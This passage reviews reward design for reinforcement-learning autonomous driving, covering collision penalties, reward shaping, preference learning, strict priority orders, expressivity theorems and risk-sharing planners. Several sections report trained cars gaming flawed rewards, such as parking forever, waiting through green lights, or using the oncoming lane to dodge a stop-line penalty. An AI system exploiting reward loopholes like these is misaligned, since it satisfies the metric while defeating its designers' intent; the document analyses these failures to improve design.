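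*DriveMind* (2025) describes an extreme case, a baseline whose reward is −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The car settled at a speed near zero. Changing the size of the penalty would make no difference, because the reward scores only collisions and a car that stands still and never crashes already has the best possible score. Designers sometimes also try to prevent overcautious driving. In *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026), the collision penalty is meant to outweigh every other aim, but an unnecessary stop is penalized as much as a correct stop is rewarded.

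Knox and colleagues reply that the never-moving car is a training problem and should be solved in training. Engineers could start with a policy that already drives fairly well, or start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the car improves. A permanently low penalty is a poor substitute because the leniency a learner needs depends on how well it drives, whereas the harm done by a crash does not. Knox and colleagues did not test this proposal and list a demonstration as future work.

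Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, got good results with a low penalty. Their reward gives up to 100 points, in proportion to how much of the route the car completes. A collision or a red-light violation ends the trip and subtracts only 1 point, so that the car is not penalized for starting to drive. A car that crashes halfway scores 50 − 1 = 49 and a parked car scores 0, so the reward fails the simplest of the eight checks.

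The resulting planner nevertheless crashed much less often than earlier planners trained by reinforcement learning. In CARLA tests, its vehicle collision rate was 0.36, compared with 2.42 for Roach, a popular earlier system, and its pedestrian collision rate was 0.01, compared with 0.45. Some of the improvement came from training on 30 times as much data as earlier work had used, which the simpler reward made possible. A reward can fail the check and still produce better driving than other rewards, at least in a simulator.

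This reward is still a poor translation of a commitment to safety, because the number of points lost in a crash depends on where it happens. Compared with completing the route, the car loses 101 points if it crashes at the start and only 2 if it crashes with 1 per cent of the route left, though the harm to a person in the road would be the same. Knox and colleagues had pointed out another problem with rewarding distance. A service that always drops its passengers halfway scores the same as one that completes half of its trips and cancels the rest, though Knox and colleagues would prefer the second for their own commutes.

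### Hints that become aims

Most of a trip's value comes at its end, so a learning system may drive for thousands of time steps before it receives feedback on whether it drove well. Designers often add rewards for behaviour that usually goes with good driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane, a practice called reward shaping. Knox and colleagues found it in 13 of the 19 publications. Some of the added terms penalised changing lanes or turning the wheel away from straight ahead, and others rewarded overtaking.

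A hint of this kind can conflict with the aim it was supposed to serve. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Fuel costs can also conflict with safety, but people want to save fuel for its own sake, unlike keeping a car in the middle of its lane, so a correctly weighted trade between fuel and safety can leave them better off.

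Some forms of shaping are harmless. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a method that gives each situation a value, Φ, and pays the car only for changes in it. Ignoring the discount that learning systems usually apply to later rewards, the bonus at each step is

Φ(next situation) − Φ(current situation).

If Φ is minus the distance from the lane centre in metres, a car that drifts out by 1 metre loses 1 point and regains it when it returns. These gains and losses cancel over the trip, so they guide the car immediately without adding a net reward for staying in the centre. Eight of the ten publications that Knox and colleagues studied closely used shaping, but none of the eight explained which rewards were hints and which were aims, or gave a guarantee of this kind.

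Jaeger and colleagues found that shaping had created a loophole in the Roach reward, which gives the car points at every step for matching a target speed. The target at a red light is zero, so a stationary car earns full points. Lights in CARLA stay red for a long time and green only briefly, and some of the trained cars learned to wait through the green for the next red. Many eventually stopped doing this, but the final policy still slowed down as it approached green lights.

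A loophole can also come from the way a reward represents a rule. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained cars by having copies of the same policy drive together on a map of Tartu, Estonia. They penalised a car for crossing the stop line at a red light, but on their map the line spans only the lane that enters the intersection. Some cars learned to avoid the line by using the oncoming lane. The researchers inspected 110 red-light violations and attribute about 16 per cent to this behaviour, and most of the rest to a difference between their definition of a violation and CARLA's. They suggest adding a penalty for driving through the intersection while the light is red, which is closer to the law's purpose.

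### Aims counted twice and aims left out

Two coefficients can penalize the same harm. If one covers collisions and another covers repair costs, damage to the car counts in both, and someone who reads only one coefficient will underestimate the total penalty for that damage. Knox and colleagues suggest excluding the car's repairs from the collision penalty, so that it covers only harm to people and other property. Overlaps like this are still common. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) reduces the reward when the time to collision is short and deducts a separate penalty when it becomes nearly critical. This may be deliberate, but it means no single coefficient gives the full penalty for a near miss.

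An aim left out of the reward has zero weight. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner list nine publications whose rewards omit comfort, and two others whose rewards penalise hard braking, a penalty that could discourage a car from making an emergency stop.

Sisask and colleagues trained a car with a reward that contained nothing about giving way to pedestrians. They set up 64 situations in which someone was waiting at a crossing, and the car stopped in 39 per cent of them. When the person was already walking across, the car stopped in front of the crossing in 14 per cent of cases, drove across behind the person in 71 per cent, and drove across in front of them in 15 per cent.

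This car had learned to avoid collisions, which often made it look courteous, but not consistently enough for a person on a crossing to rely on it. The result was similar at intersections. In 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a stop line, there were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59 per cent of them. Hiding the stop lines from the cars changed who gave way in only one of the 63 encounters. The researchers did not reward yielding at these lines, partly because they had not found a general way to determine whether a car had yielded.

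### Tuning until the car drives well

Eight of the teams that Knox and colleagues contacted described how they chose their coefficients. All eight started with a weighted sum, trained a car, watched it drive, and adjusted the coefficients or the aims until they were satisfied.

This tuning can produce a car that drives well in the tests, but the coefficients then no longer express anybody's view of what matters. If an engineer halves the collision penalty because the car will not leave its parking space, the new number reflects the limits of one learning algorithm after a certain amount of training. A stronger algorithm, or the same one with more training, may drive quite differently under the same penalty. The tuning also biases comparisons between algorithms in favour of the one used during tuning. Knox and colleagues accept changes to hints that the designer keeps separate from the true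 reward, and changes made because the designer has watched the car drive and learned something about what people want.

As an alternative, they suggest expressing every aim in money. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million, based on what people will pay for small reductions in the risk of death. If a 10 km trip is worth $20 to the passenger and the only possible harm is one death, the indifference point is one fatal crash per 580,000 trips, or 5.8 million km. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues used a figure of about one death per million hours for human drivers, which is one per 50 million km at 50 km/h. Pricing in money gives a defensible number, but a fleet more than eight times as deadly as human drivers would still pass this test. The indifference point only marks where driving becomes better than not driving, so a company that has promised to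 be safer than people needs a separate target.

### What has changed since 2021

The 2024 review by Abouelazm and his co-authors found many of the same practices. Most of the reward functions it covered were plain sums, and others used coefficients that their designers had tuned by hand. The simplest safety term, a fixed penalty for any collision, is the same for a low-speed bump as for hitting a pedestrian at speed. None of the reviewed designs adapted its reward to the driving context. The review found no framework for validating a reward apart from the eight sanity checks, which people have to apply by hand. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists distance from the lane centre among the most frequently used reward terms in CARLA research, so designers still use shaping too.

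Members of the same group then designed a reward to address these faults. In *Balancing Progress and Safety*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025) arrange the aims in a hierarchy and give each level below progress a quarter of the weight of the level above, so progress has a weight of 1, driving style 0.25 and comfort 0.0625. They also add a risk term, based partly on the RSS safe distance, that penalises the car for getting too close to others before any collision happens. They tested the design in CARLA at intersections without traffic lights and report that it lowers collision rates by 21 per cent on average compared with baseline rewards.

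The 21 is a difference in percentage points, and the baseline that matches it is the paper's own reward without the risk term. The collision rate fell by about two-fifths in relative terms, but the cars also left the road more often.

| Traffic density | Collisions, without → with risk term | Left the road, without → with | Reached the goal, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.5% → 19.6% | 0.2% → 7.3% | 64.0% → 73.1% |
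| 0.75 | 53.9% → 30.5% | 0.1% → 8.9% | 45.5% → 60.6% |
| 1.0 | 62.7% → 38.8% | 0.0% → 12.8% | 36.3% → 48.4% |

If collisions and road departures both count as failures, the average improvement is about 11 or 12 percentage points instead of 21. The researchers describe the departures in dense traffic as a necessary trade-off. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on what is beside the road, which the simulation does not account for.

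The hierarchy also still adds weighted terms, so it still sets exchange rates between them. Arriving earns up to 50 points, and a collision loses between 25 and 50 depending on speed. If only these end-of-trip rewards count and a parked car scores 0, driving scores the same as staying parked at a rate of one top-speed crash per 1.5 trips. The researchers tuned the overall size of these rewards "empirically". A strict ranking, in which no amount of comfort can compensate for a collision, would avoid the exchange rate but has its own difficulties.

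Designs from 2026 are better in some respects. *CRAFT*, Sisask and colleagues, and *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) all penalize faster impacts more heavily and publish their coefficients, so outsiders can compare the penalty for a crash with the rewards for driving. The penalties are still low. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, reaching a goal earns 1 point and a collision at 10 m/s loses between 1 and 4. Sisask and colleagues give 0.25 points for each waypoint along the route, and their highest penalty for a collision at that speed is 2 points, or eight waypoints. The waypoints are about five seconds apart, so the penalty cancels the reward for about 40 seconds of driving. The car also loses whatever it would have earned had the crash not ended its run.

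These low penalties are partly deliberate. Both projects vary the coefficients at random between cars so that the simulated traffic includes both reckless and careful drivers. Because each car receives its own coefficients as an input, Sisask and colleagues could also measure how a coefficient affects behaviour, which few studies have done. Pairs in which both cars had a collision coefficient below 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, made up 1 per cent of all pairs but 8 per cent of collisions. The coefficient for hitting the edge of the road had a clear effect at low values but none above 0.25. Doubling a coefficient can therefore leave the driving unchanged, so a company could accurately report such an increase, and present it as a safety improvement, without having made the road any safer.

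### Learning the coefficients from people

Engineers can also estimate coefficients from human judgements. (Some teams now ask language models to write them.) One method shows people pairs of short driving clips and asks which they prefer. The software then looks for coefficients that give the preferred clips higher scores. The usual model says that if clips A and B have total rewards R_A and R_B, people choose A with probability

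1 / (1 + e^−(R_A − R_B)).

Equal scores give an even split, and a lead of 1 point gives A about 73 per cent of the choices.

Suppose that in one pair, a car passes a cyclist with half a metre more room but arrives 10 seconds later, and 73 per cent of people prefer it. In another pair, the extra half metre adds 30 seconds to the trip, and people are evenly divided. The second result means that half a metre is worth 30 seconds. The first means that half a metre is worth 1 point more than 10 seconds. Together they give 0.05 points per second and 3 points per metre, without anyone having to state an exchange rate.

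The engineers still have to decide which aims to measure. Splash water, for example, counts in this calculation only because someone included it. Knox and colleagues add that there is no obvious way to check a learned reward without already knowing the right answer. They recommend applying the sanity checks to learned rewards as well.

The answers may also depend on how well people believe the car drives. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a short road along a cliff edge and a longer one further inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, so a rater who assumes perfect driving will prefer it. A car trained on that preference may take the cliff road, drive imperfectly and go over the edge.

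To test whether beliefs affect real raters, the researchers showed one group a video of a car driving well and another group a video of a car drifting across lanes and crashing into obstacles. A third group saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving. In each pair, one clip showed faster driving and the other showed driving that left more room for error. After the researchers excluded inattentive participants and balanced the groups, each group had 46 people.

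People who watched the bad driver favored the cautious clips more than people who watched the good one did (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from people who saw no video. The analysis used only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence, so it shows that beliefs can shift preferences but is weak evidence of how much they do so in ordinary rating work.

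Dandekar and colleagues used a simulation on a small grid with cliffs to test whether a rater's wrong beliefs about a learner's error rate lead to worse policies. They gave the learner a fixed rate of random errors and generated preferences from a simulated rater who assumed some error rate, correct or not. When the learner made no errors, a rater who knew this produced an average score of 7.92, while one who assumed an error rate of 0.5 produced 3.47. When the error rate was 0.5, a rater who knew this produced −7.36, while one who assumed no errors produced −8.45. Correct beliefs led to the highest scores at three of the four error rates. The exception was 0.1, where a rater who assumed no errors produced 3.11 and one with the correct belief produced 1.47.

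The researchers recommend showing raters recordings of the car's current driving before asking for their preferences, and updating the recordings as the car improves. They warn that the recordings must be representative, because a company could steer raters towards the answers it wants by hiding the car's failures. Raters who have seen only the car's best drives may choose the faster clips more readily, and the fitted coefficients will then give less weight to caution.

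Better recordings would still not determine how heavily to penalize a crash. When every clip shows legal driving, as in this study, the answers can show how people trade time against caution, but not how many late arrivals they consider as bad as one collision.

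## Priorities between values and the sharing of risk

Reward coefficients set trade-offs between aims, such as how many seconds of delay to accept to give a cyclist half a metre of room. But "safety first" ranks one aim above another, and "no group of road users should come off badly" requires a balance between people. An engineer who writes either commitment as a weighted sum may find that no weights produce the intended behaviour.

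### A compromise that no weights select

Suppose a planner can follow one of three policies, which engineers have scored for how well they protect pedestrians and cyclists. The first scores (10, 0), the second (4, 4) and the third (0, 10). If pedestrians get a weight of w and cyclists 1 − w, with w between 0 and 1, the totals are

10w, 4 and 10(1 − w).

Either w or 1 − w is at least a half, so one of the lopsided policies always scores 5 or more, while the compromise of (4, 4) always scores 4 and loses. A compromise of (6, 6) would win for any w between 0.4 and 0.6. If the policies are plotted on a graph, a compromise can have the highest weighted sum only if it lies above the straight line between the two extremes, and (4, 4) lies below it.

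The planner could also toss a coin before each trip and follow the first policy on heads and the third on tails. That gives (5, 5) on average, which beats the compromise on both aims. But on every trip, one of the two groups gets no protection. Whether the coin toss is an acceptable substitute depends on whether the commitment is to protect both groups on average or on every trip.

| How the policies are scored | (10, 0) | (4, 4) | (0, 10) | Coin toss |
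|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Lower of the two average scores | 0 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Lower score on each trip, then averaged | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of square roots on each trip, then averaged | 3.2 | 4 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

A company that promises equal protection over a year's driving should prefer the coin toss. If it promises that everyone its cars pass will get reasonable room, it should prefer the compromise, and it needs to score each trip separately. Maximizing the weighted sum does not guarantee the coin toss either. At equal weights the coin toss ties with both extremes, and at any other weights one extreme scores higher, so training could produce a fleet that protects only pedestrians.

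### Safety first

A lexicographic order is a strict ranking of aims in which a lower aim counts only between options that tie on every higher aim. With a short list of options, a large enough weight on the higher aim can produce the same ranking. Suppose a car has three ways past a parked van, with safety and speed scores of (10, 0), (9, 50) and (5, 100). If safety has a weight of W and speed a weight of 1, the totals are 10W, 9W + 50 and 5W + 100. Any W above 50 ranks the three in order of safety. In general, W is large enough if it exceeds the largest gain in speed divided by the smallest nonzero difference in safety.

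A real car can choose any speed and any distance from the van, so the smallest difference in safety may be as close to zero as one likes. Suppose that giving up an amount x of safety gains √x of speed, so that the first small sacrifices bring the largest gains. The score is

√x − Wx,

which is highest at x = 1/(4W²). "Safety first" requires x = 0. With W = 10 the planner gives up 0.0025 units of safety, and with W = 1,000 it gives up 0.00000025. A larger weight shrinks the sacrifice but never removes it. (If each unit of safety bought a fixed amount of speed, a large enough weight would choose x = 0, so the result depends on the shape of the trade.)

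Few people would object to a sacrifice of 0.00000025. A worse problem with the strict order is that two options almost never tie when risk varies continuously, so the lower-ranked aims almost never affect the choice. Driving carries more risk of a collision than staying parked, so a car that ranks collision risk strictly first would never drive. People who say "safety first" usually mean that speed may count once the car is safe enough, and someone has to decide how safe that is.

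### What a reward function can express

These examples are cases of general results about reinforcement learning. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, studied the standard kind of reward, called a Markov reward, which depends only on the current situation and action. They considered three ways of stating a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trips. For each, they proved that there are tasks no Markov reward can capture.

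One of their examples carries over to a car that passes two junctions on every trip and should, in fairness to other traffic, give way at exactly one of them. Let the reward be a₁ for giving way at the first junction and b₁ for going first there, with a₂ and b₂ for the second. Both acceptable policies have to earn the highest possible total, M:

a₁ + b₂ = M and b₁ + a₂ = M.

Adding these gives a₁ + a₂ + b₁ + b₂ = 2M. Always giving way earns a total of a₁ + a₂, and never giving way earns b₁ + b₂. Neither total can exceed M, so both must equal M, and both unacceptable policies earn the maximum reward.

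If the car stored what it did at the first junction, the reward at the second could depend on that action, which would solve this problem. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* leaves such memory out, but *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) notes that later work by Abel's group resolved one of the counterexamples by constructing a richer description of the state. The designer would still have to know what information the car needs to store.

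Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a given task and environment or reports that none exists. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies in very small environments, and in nearly every setting some sets had no suitable reward. The share without one grew as the acceptable policies became more different from each other. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. Two towns may therefore need different rewards to express the same commitment.

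*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the clearest result on priorities between aims. If a single reward ranks all policies in the same order as some combination of aims, then that combination is equivalent to a weighted sum. So, apart from trivial cases, no single reward can express a lexicographic order, a rule that judges a policy by the aim it serves worst, or a rule that maximises one aim once another has reached a set level.

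The theorem is about the ranking of all policies. Skalse and Abate point out that for any single policy that always takes the same action in the same situation, there is a reward that ranks it best. They use the stricter test because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly. Driving is such an environment. A reward that ranks the ideal driving policy first can still rank a fast, careless policy above a slow, careful one, and the company may end up deploying one of those two.

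Skalse and Abate compare their theorem to one the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Harsanyi showed that if a group's preferences follow expected utility, and the group is indifferent whenever every member is, then the group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities. If the aims in a car's reward are the interests of different road users, the same restriction applies to a single reward. It can give a cyclist's interests more weight than a passenger's, but it cannot rank policies by how the worst-off person fares.

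Square roots favoured the compromise in the table because they reward balance within a trip. But when later rewards are discounted, as is usual in practice, no Markov reward adds up to the square root of another reward's total, or to any other standard formula for risk aversion. An engineer therefore cannot make a car risk-averse just by rescaling its reward at each step.

The other result covers instructions about what a car could do, such as "always be able to return to the start". A reward can express such an instruction in one known environment, but no single reward can express it in all environments. The safe distance in RSS is an instruction of this kind because it concerns whether the car could stop, and RSS can state it as a formula only by assuming how hard each car can brake.

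### Limits and multipliers

A car can still learn such tasks, as Skalse and Abate stress, but the training method has to use more than one reward. One option is a hard constraint, such as choosing the fastest policy among those that keep collisions below a limit. In the first example, a planner that maximises the protection of pedestrians on condition that cyclists score at least 3 on every trip would choose (4, 4). If the condition applies only to averages, as in Skalse and Abate's definition, the best choice is to follow the first policy on 70 per cent of trips and the third on the rest, which gives (7, 3). The engineer no longer sets an exchange rate, but has to set the limit and say whether it applies to each trip or to the average.

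A learning system cannot check in advance which policies meet the limit, so constrained learning usually works with a penalty that adjusts itself. The system maximises

task reward − λ × collisions,

and after each round of training it updates the multiplier λ by

λ ← λ + η × (c − d), but never below zero,

where c is the measured collision rate, d is the limit and η sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose the limit is 1 collision per 1,000 trips, the car has 4, and η is 1,000. The multiplier rises by 3. When collisions fall below the limit, it comes down again.

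This automates what the designers in the previous section did by hand when they watched the car drive and changed the penalty. They had no stated target, whereas here the limit is public and the penalty follows from it. The final λ is still an exchange rate, but it depends on the limit and the difficulty of the training roads, so it doesn't represent the company's view of what a collision is worth.

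At any given moment the system still maximises a weighted sum, so it still cannot choose some compromises. With a multiplier λ on the cyclists' score, it chooses (10, 0) when λ is below 1 and (0, 10) when λ is above 1. As λ changes, it switches between these two options and never chooses (4, 4).

### Lexicographic learning

*Safety embedding*, by Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, compares constrained learning with lexicographic learning. Constraints are more flexible when some risk is tolerable, but the engineer has to know the range of the cost in advance. Lexicographic learning improves a lower-priority aim only if the higher-priority ones do not get worse, and it generally needs less computation.

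The version they use also relies on multipliers. The weight on safety rises when the training error for safety exceeds its recent average by more than a tolerance, and falls otherwise. The tolerance starts high, to keep the car from settling too early on overcautious driving, and shrinks towards zero. Designers therefore still have to choose the tolerance and the schedule on which it shrinks.

Mayoral-Macau and colleagues then turn the strict order back into fixed weights. They use the final values of the internal weights from training to combine the safety and task rewards into a single reward that other developers can use to train cars. An earlier method searched for these weights by training repeatedly, which took up about 86 per cent of its computation. Skalse and Abate proved that fixed weights can't reproduce the whole order, so the method can at most make safe policies score higher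 than unsafe ones in the environment where the weights were found. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues describe the project as work in progress, and they set out to test, among other things, whether the weights carry over to other roads.

Their driving set-up also shows that ranking one aim strictly above another does not settle what each aim contains. Safety, the top-ranked aim, is a sum of rewards and penalties. At each step the car earns up to 0.125 points for staying in the centre of its lane and up to 0.5 for using the right-hand lane, and it loses up to 0.7 for driving below 20 km/h. A collision or leaving the road subtracts 2,000. Ignoring discounting, a collision therefore cancels the points from 3,200 steps of driving perfectly in the centre of the right-hand lane. The penalty for driving slowly keeps the car from staying parked, but it also makes a minimum speed part of safety. Someone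 who reads only that the car "always prioritises safety" would not expect safety to include a minimum speed, or lane-keeping to offset a collision.

### Ranked rules

Rulebooks, which Andrea Censi and colleagues introduced in 2019, apply the ranking to individual rules. In *Incorporating System-level Safety Requirements in Perception Models via Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Lane and colleagues (2024) describe a rule as a function that scores a complete record of a drive. The score is zero if the drive complied and grows with the severity of the violation. If the rulebook ranks all the rules in a single order of importance, the better of two drives is the one with the lower score on the highest-ranked rule where they differ. Censi's version also allows some rules to have equal or undefined rank.

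The planner never adds up violations of different rules, so it doesn't need a common unit for them. In the earlier example, a planner had to either speed or leave too small a gap, and changing the units changed its choice. If the rulebook ranks the gap above the speed limit, the planner speeds regardless of the units.

Rulebooks also ease the problem of ties, because every drive that complies with a rule scores exactly zero on it. Many drives therefore tie on the top rule, and lower rules can decide between them. The threshold between compliance and violation is what makes the ranking usable. If the rule is "keep 2 metres from cyclists", a car that passes at 2.1 metres gains nothing under that rule by moving out to 3, so the planner can consider the time saved by staying closer. Below 2 metres, the strict order applies again, and the planner accepts any delay to gain another centimetre.

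The ranking can also get lost when someone applies a rulebook. Fan and colleagues wrote four rules, for avoiding collisions, keeping clear of obstacles, not braking unnecessarily and making progress, and used them to train a car's object detector in simulation. But they left out the priorities among them and converted the violation scores into a reward.

### Reputation as a weight

*HAVA* (Varys, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) separates two kinds of norm. Safety and legal norms are mandatory, and the system replaces any action that would break one with the closest permitted action. Social norms, such as how sharply people accelerate, come from recordings of driving, and the car may break them, but with a penalty that depends on its reputation, a number w between 0 and 1 that is part of its state. Positive rewards are multiplied by w and negative ones by 2 − w, so a car with a reputation of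 0 earns nothing for progress and loses twice as much for delay.

The reputation depends on two numbers. The tolerance τ is how far an action may depart from the norm before the reputation drops to zero. The forgiveness rate α determines how quickly good behaviour restores it. Varys and colleagues show the effect of α in a small grid where reaching the goal earns 100 points, each step subtracts 1, and the social norm is to stay off the lawn. A lost reputation takes 4 steps to recover when α is 10 and 9 steps when α is 1.2. The table gives the total reward for three routes.

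| Route | α = 10 | α = 5 | α = 1.6 | α = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses the most lawn | 86 | 15 | −7 | −8 |
| Crosses less lawn | 76 | 75 | 73 | 27 |
| Keeps off the lawn | 67 | 67 | 67 | 67 |

The norm and the goal are the same in every column, but keeping off the lawn scores highest only in the last. Varys and colleagues suggest lowering α until the compliant route scores highest, which works when the designer already knows which route is right.

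They also trained a car to cross a busy junction, with a tolerance of 1 km/h. Simulated human drivers took about 22 seconds. A car with only the mandatory rules took 15 seconds because it accelerated very hard, and a car with only the learned norms took 16 because it did not stop for a vehicle that had priority. With both kinds of norm and an α of 0.1, at which a lost reputation takes about 4.5 seconds of good behaviour to restore, the car took 22.5 seconds and its driving was statistically indistinguishable from that of the simulated humans. With higher values of α it took about 20 seconds. Since they chose α by trying values until the car drove like the recordings, the match shows that the method can reproduce a known driving style, but it is weaker evidence of how the car would drive in situations the recordings do not cover.

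### Duties as constraints, consequences as costs

When several people share a road, putting one aim ahead of another often also puts some people ahead of others. Gerdes and Thornton compare consequentialism, which judges an action by its results, to a planner that minimises a cost. They compare deontology, which holds that some duties bind whatever the results, to a constraint. They conclude that a car needs both approaches.

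A controller that only minimizes costs can make perverse choices. Gerdes and Thornton take an example from the engineer Noah Goodall, in which a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists picks the one with a helmet because that rider is more likely to survive. The calculation is correct for that crash, but choosing this way punishes people for wearing helmets. Gerdes and Thornton instead propose three duties in strict order of priority: avoid colliding with pedestrians or cyclists, then with other vehicles, then with anything else.

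In their view, traffic law fits better as a cost. Human drivers cross a double line to pass a double-parked car and drive slightly above the limit to keep up with traffic, which suggests they weigh these laws against other aims.

Sometimes no action satisfies every duty. Engineers then use a soft constraint, which the planner satisfies when it can and otherwise violates at a very high penalty. Gerdes and Thornton express the order of the duties through the size of these penalties, so weights return in the cases where the order matters most. Suppose the weights are 100 for people, 10 for vehicles and 1 for objects. If the planner counts only whether a collision happens, it will hit a car to spare a pedestrian, and would hit the pedestrian only if the alternative were hitting more than ten cars. But if it measures a violation by how many metres its path overlaps the other party, brushing a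 pedestrian by 5 centimetres carries a penalty of 100 × 0.05 = 5, and running 60 centimetres into a car carries a penalty of 10 × 0.6 = 6. The planner then brushes the pedestrian, even though the duties and weights are the same.

### A planner that shares out risk

Unavoidable collisions are rare, but every overtaking manoeuvre shifts a little risk from one person to another. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner that makes this distribution of risk explicit. The planner generates many possible paths and estimates the risk to each road user on each one. It excludes paths above a maximum acceptable risk, unless no others remain, and then chooses the available path with the lowest cost function value.

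Risk here is the probability of a collision times the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. The harm estimate starts from the change in speed that a collision would cause. For road user A in a collision with B, this is

Δv = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × (relative speed).

If a 1,500 kg car hits a 90 kg cyclist at a relative speed of 5 m/s, the cyclist's speed changes by 4.7 m/s and the car's by 0.3 m/s. A formula fitted to American crash records converts the change in speed into the probability of a serious injury, with separate versions for people inside and outside vehicles. The planner ignores age, sex and property damage.

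The cost of a path adds terms for risk, comfort and progress. If every path exceeds the acceptable risk, the planner drops comfort and progress and considers only risk. The risk term combines four principles:

w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R.

- J_B is the average risk over all road users, so a low value means little risk overall.
- J_E is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users, so it favours equality.
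- J_M is the greatest harm that anyone might suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power γ of at least 1. It protects whoever could be worst off.
- J_R reduces the weight of people who are responsible for the danger, for instance because they broke a traffic rule. Drivers of motor vehicles always bear a small share.

The maximum acceptable risk is the fifth principle.

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner with equal weights, as an example, but equal weights don't give the principles equal influence. Suppose the worst possible harm is 0.5 and typical risks are around 0.03. With γ = 1, the third term is 0.5, much larger than the others. With γ = 10, it is about 0.001 and hardly matters. The exponent γ therefore acts as an additional, unlisted weight.

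The principles can also conflict. Suppose an automated car can take either of two paths near a cyclist, and the worst possible harm is the same on both. On path A, the car's passengers face a risk of 0.01 and the cyclist 0.05. On path B, both face 0.05. The average risk is 0.03 on A and 0.05 on B, while the difference in risk is 0.04 on A and zero on B. With equal weights, the total cost is 0.07 for A and 0.05 for B, so the planner chooses B, even though B is no better for the cyclist and exposes the passengers to five times the risk. Philosophers call this levelling down, and many regard it as a serious objection to valuing equality for its own sake. A lower weight on equality avoids it here, since the planner chooses A if w_E is less than half of w_B.

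The formula for responsibility also needs care. The paper's equation prints J_B in the last place instead of J_R, which would cancel the first principle. Even with J_R restored, the scaling is inconsistent, because J_B divides by the number of road users but J_R, as printed, does not. With five road users, a pedestrian with a responsibility of 0.3 would have a weight of 1/5 − 0.3 = −0.1 in these two terms, so a planner built from the equations alone would gain by endangering the pedestrian. The accompanying explanation rules this out, and dividing both terms by five gives a weight of 0.14, which is lower than the usual 0.2 but still positive.

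Geisslinger and colleagues ran the ethical planner on 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded and some designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimises only its own risk, and a standard one, which ignores risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, the ethical planner's own risk was similar to the selfish planner's, but the risk to others was significantly lower, especially for pedestrians and cyclists. The standard planner put everyone at more risk than either of the others.

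The harm in the accidents that occurred supported this less clearly. Harm to other road users was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, which the researchers attributed to imprecise risk estimates and the small number of accidents. They left the responsibility principle out of the test because the simulated traffic followed fixed paths and did not react to the car, so the results do not show its effect.

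### Whose estimate of the risk

The planner estimates everyone's risk from the information available to the automated car. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) objects that the other people on the road may know less. If the car overtakes through another driver's blind spot and pulls in ahead, it has the information to determine that the manoeuvre is safe, but the other driver could not have predicted it.

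One planner also estimates how uncertain other road users are about what it will do, and was tested in 683 simulated scenarios with three settings. The egoistic setting counts only the car's own view of the risk, the altruistic one counts only the views of others, and the collective one averages the two. Compared with the egoistic setting, the collective one raised the car's own risk by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent and lowered the risk to each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. The altruistic setting produced the most risk overall, because it exposed the car to much more danger without making others consistently safer.

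The collective setting is also a choice of weights, half for oneself and half for everyone else. Tolksdorf and colleagues set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand at three levels, because models for estimating it are still at an early stage. Their simulated traffic also did not react to the car.

### Utilitarian and Kantian rewards

A more direct attempt to program ethical theories comes from Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*. Their system takes over when braking can no longer prevent a collision, and chooses between staying on course, swerving left and swerving right. The reward is

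0.3 × (basic safety) + 0.7 × (learned human preferences) + λ × (an explicit ethical term),

where λ is 0 or 1 and is normally 0. The utilitarian version of the explicit term deducts points in proportion to the number of people injured. The Kantian version deducts 100 points if the car swerves and hits someone, because the car would then be using that person as a means of saving others.

To measure accuracy, the researchers also recorded the right answer under each theory for 200 scenarios. The utilitarian answer is the action that injures the fewest pedestrians, and the Kantian answer is always to stay on course. This Kantian answer does not match the Kantian reward term. The term deducts nothing for swerving onto an empty verge, but the answer key marks that swerve as wrong. The term also deducts nothing for driving straight into five people. A Kantian might well reject both versions, and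 a reader could not detect the disagreement from the weight of 100 or the label "Kantian".

With the explicit term switched off and preferences learned from human raters, the utilitarian system gave the right answer in 42.5 per cent of the test scenarios, compared with 90.3 per cent without the human feedback. Swerving left was correct in half of the 200 scenarios, so always swerving left would have scored about 50 per cent on the full set. The system trained on preferences never swerved left. The Kantian system learned to stay on course every time, but because the right answer never varied, the researchers treat this only as a check that the training worked.

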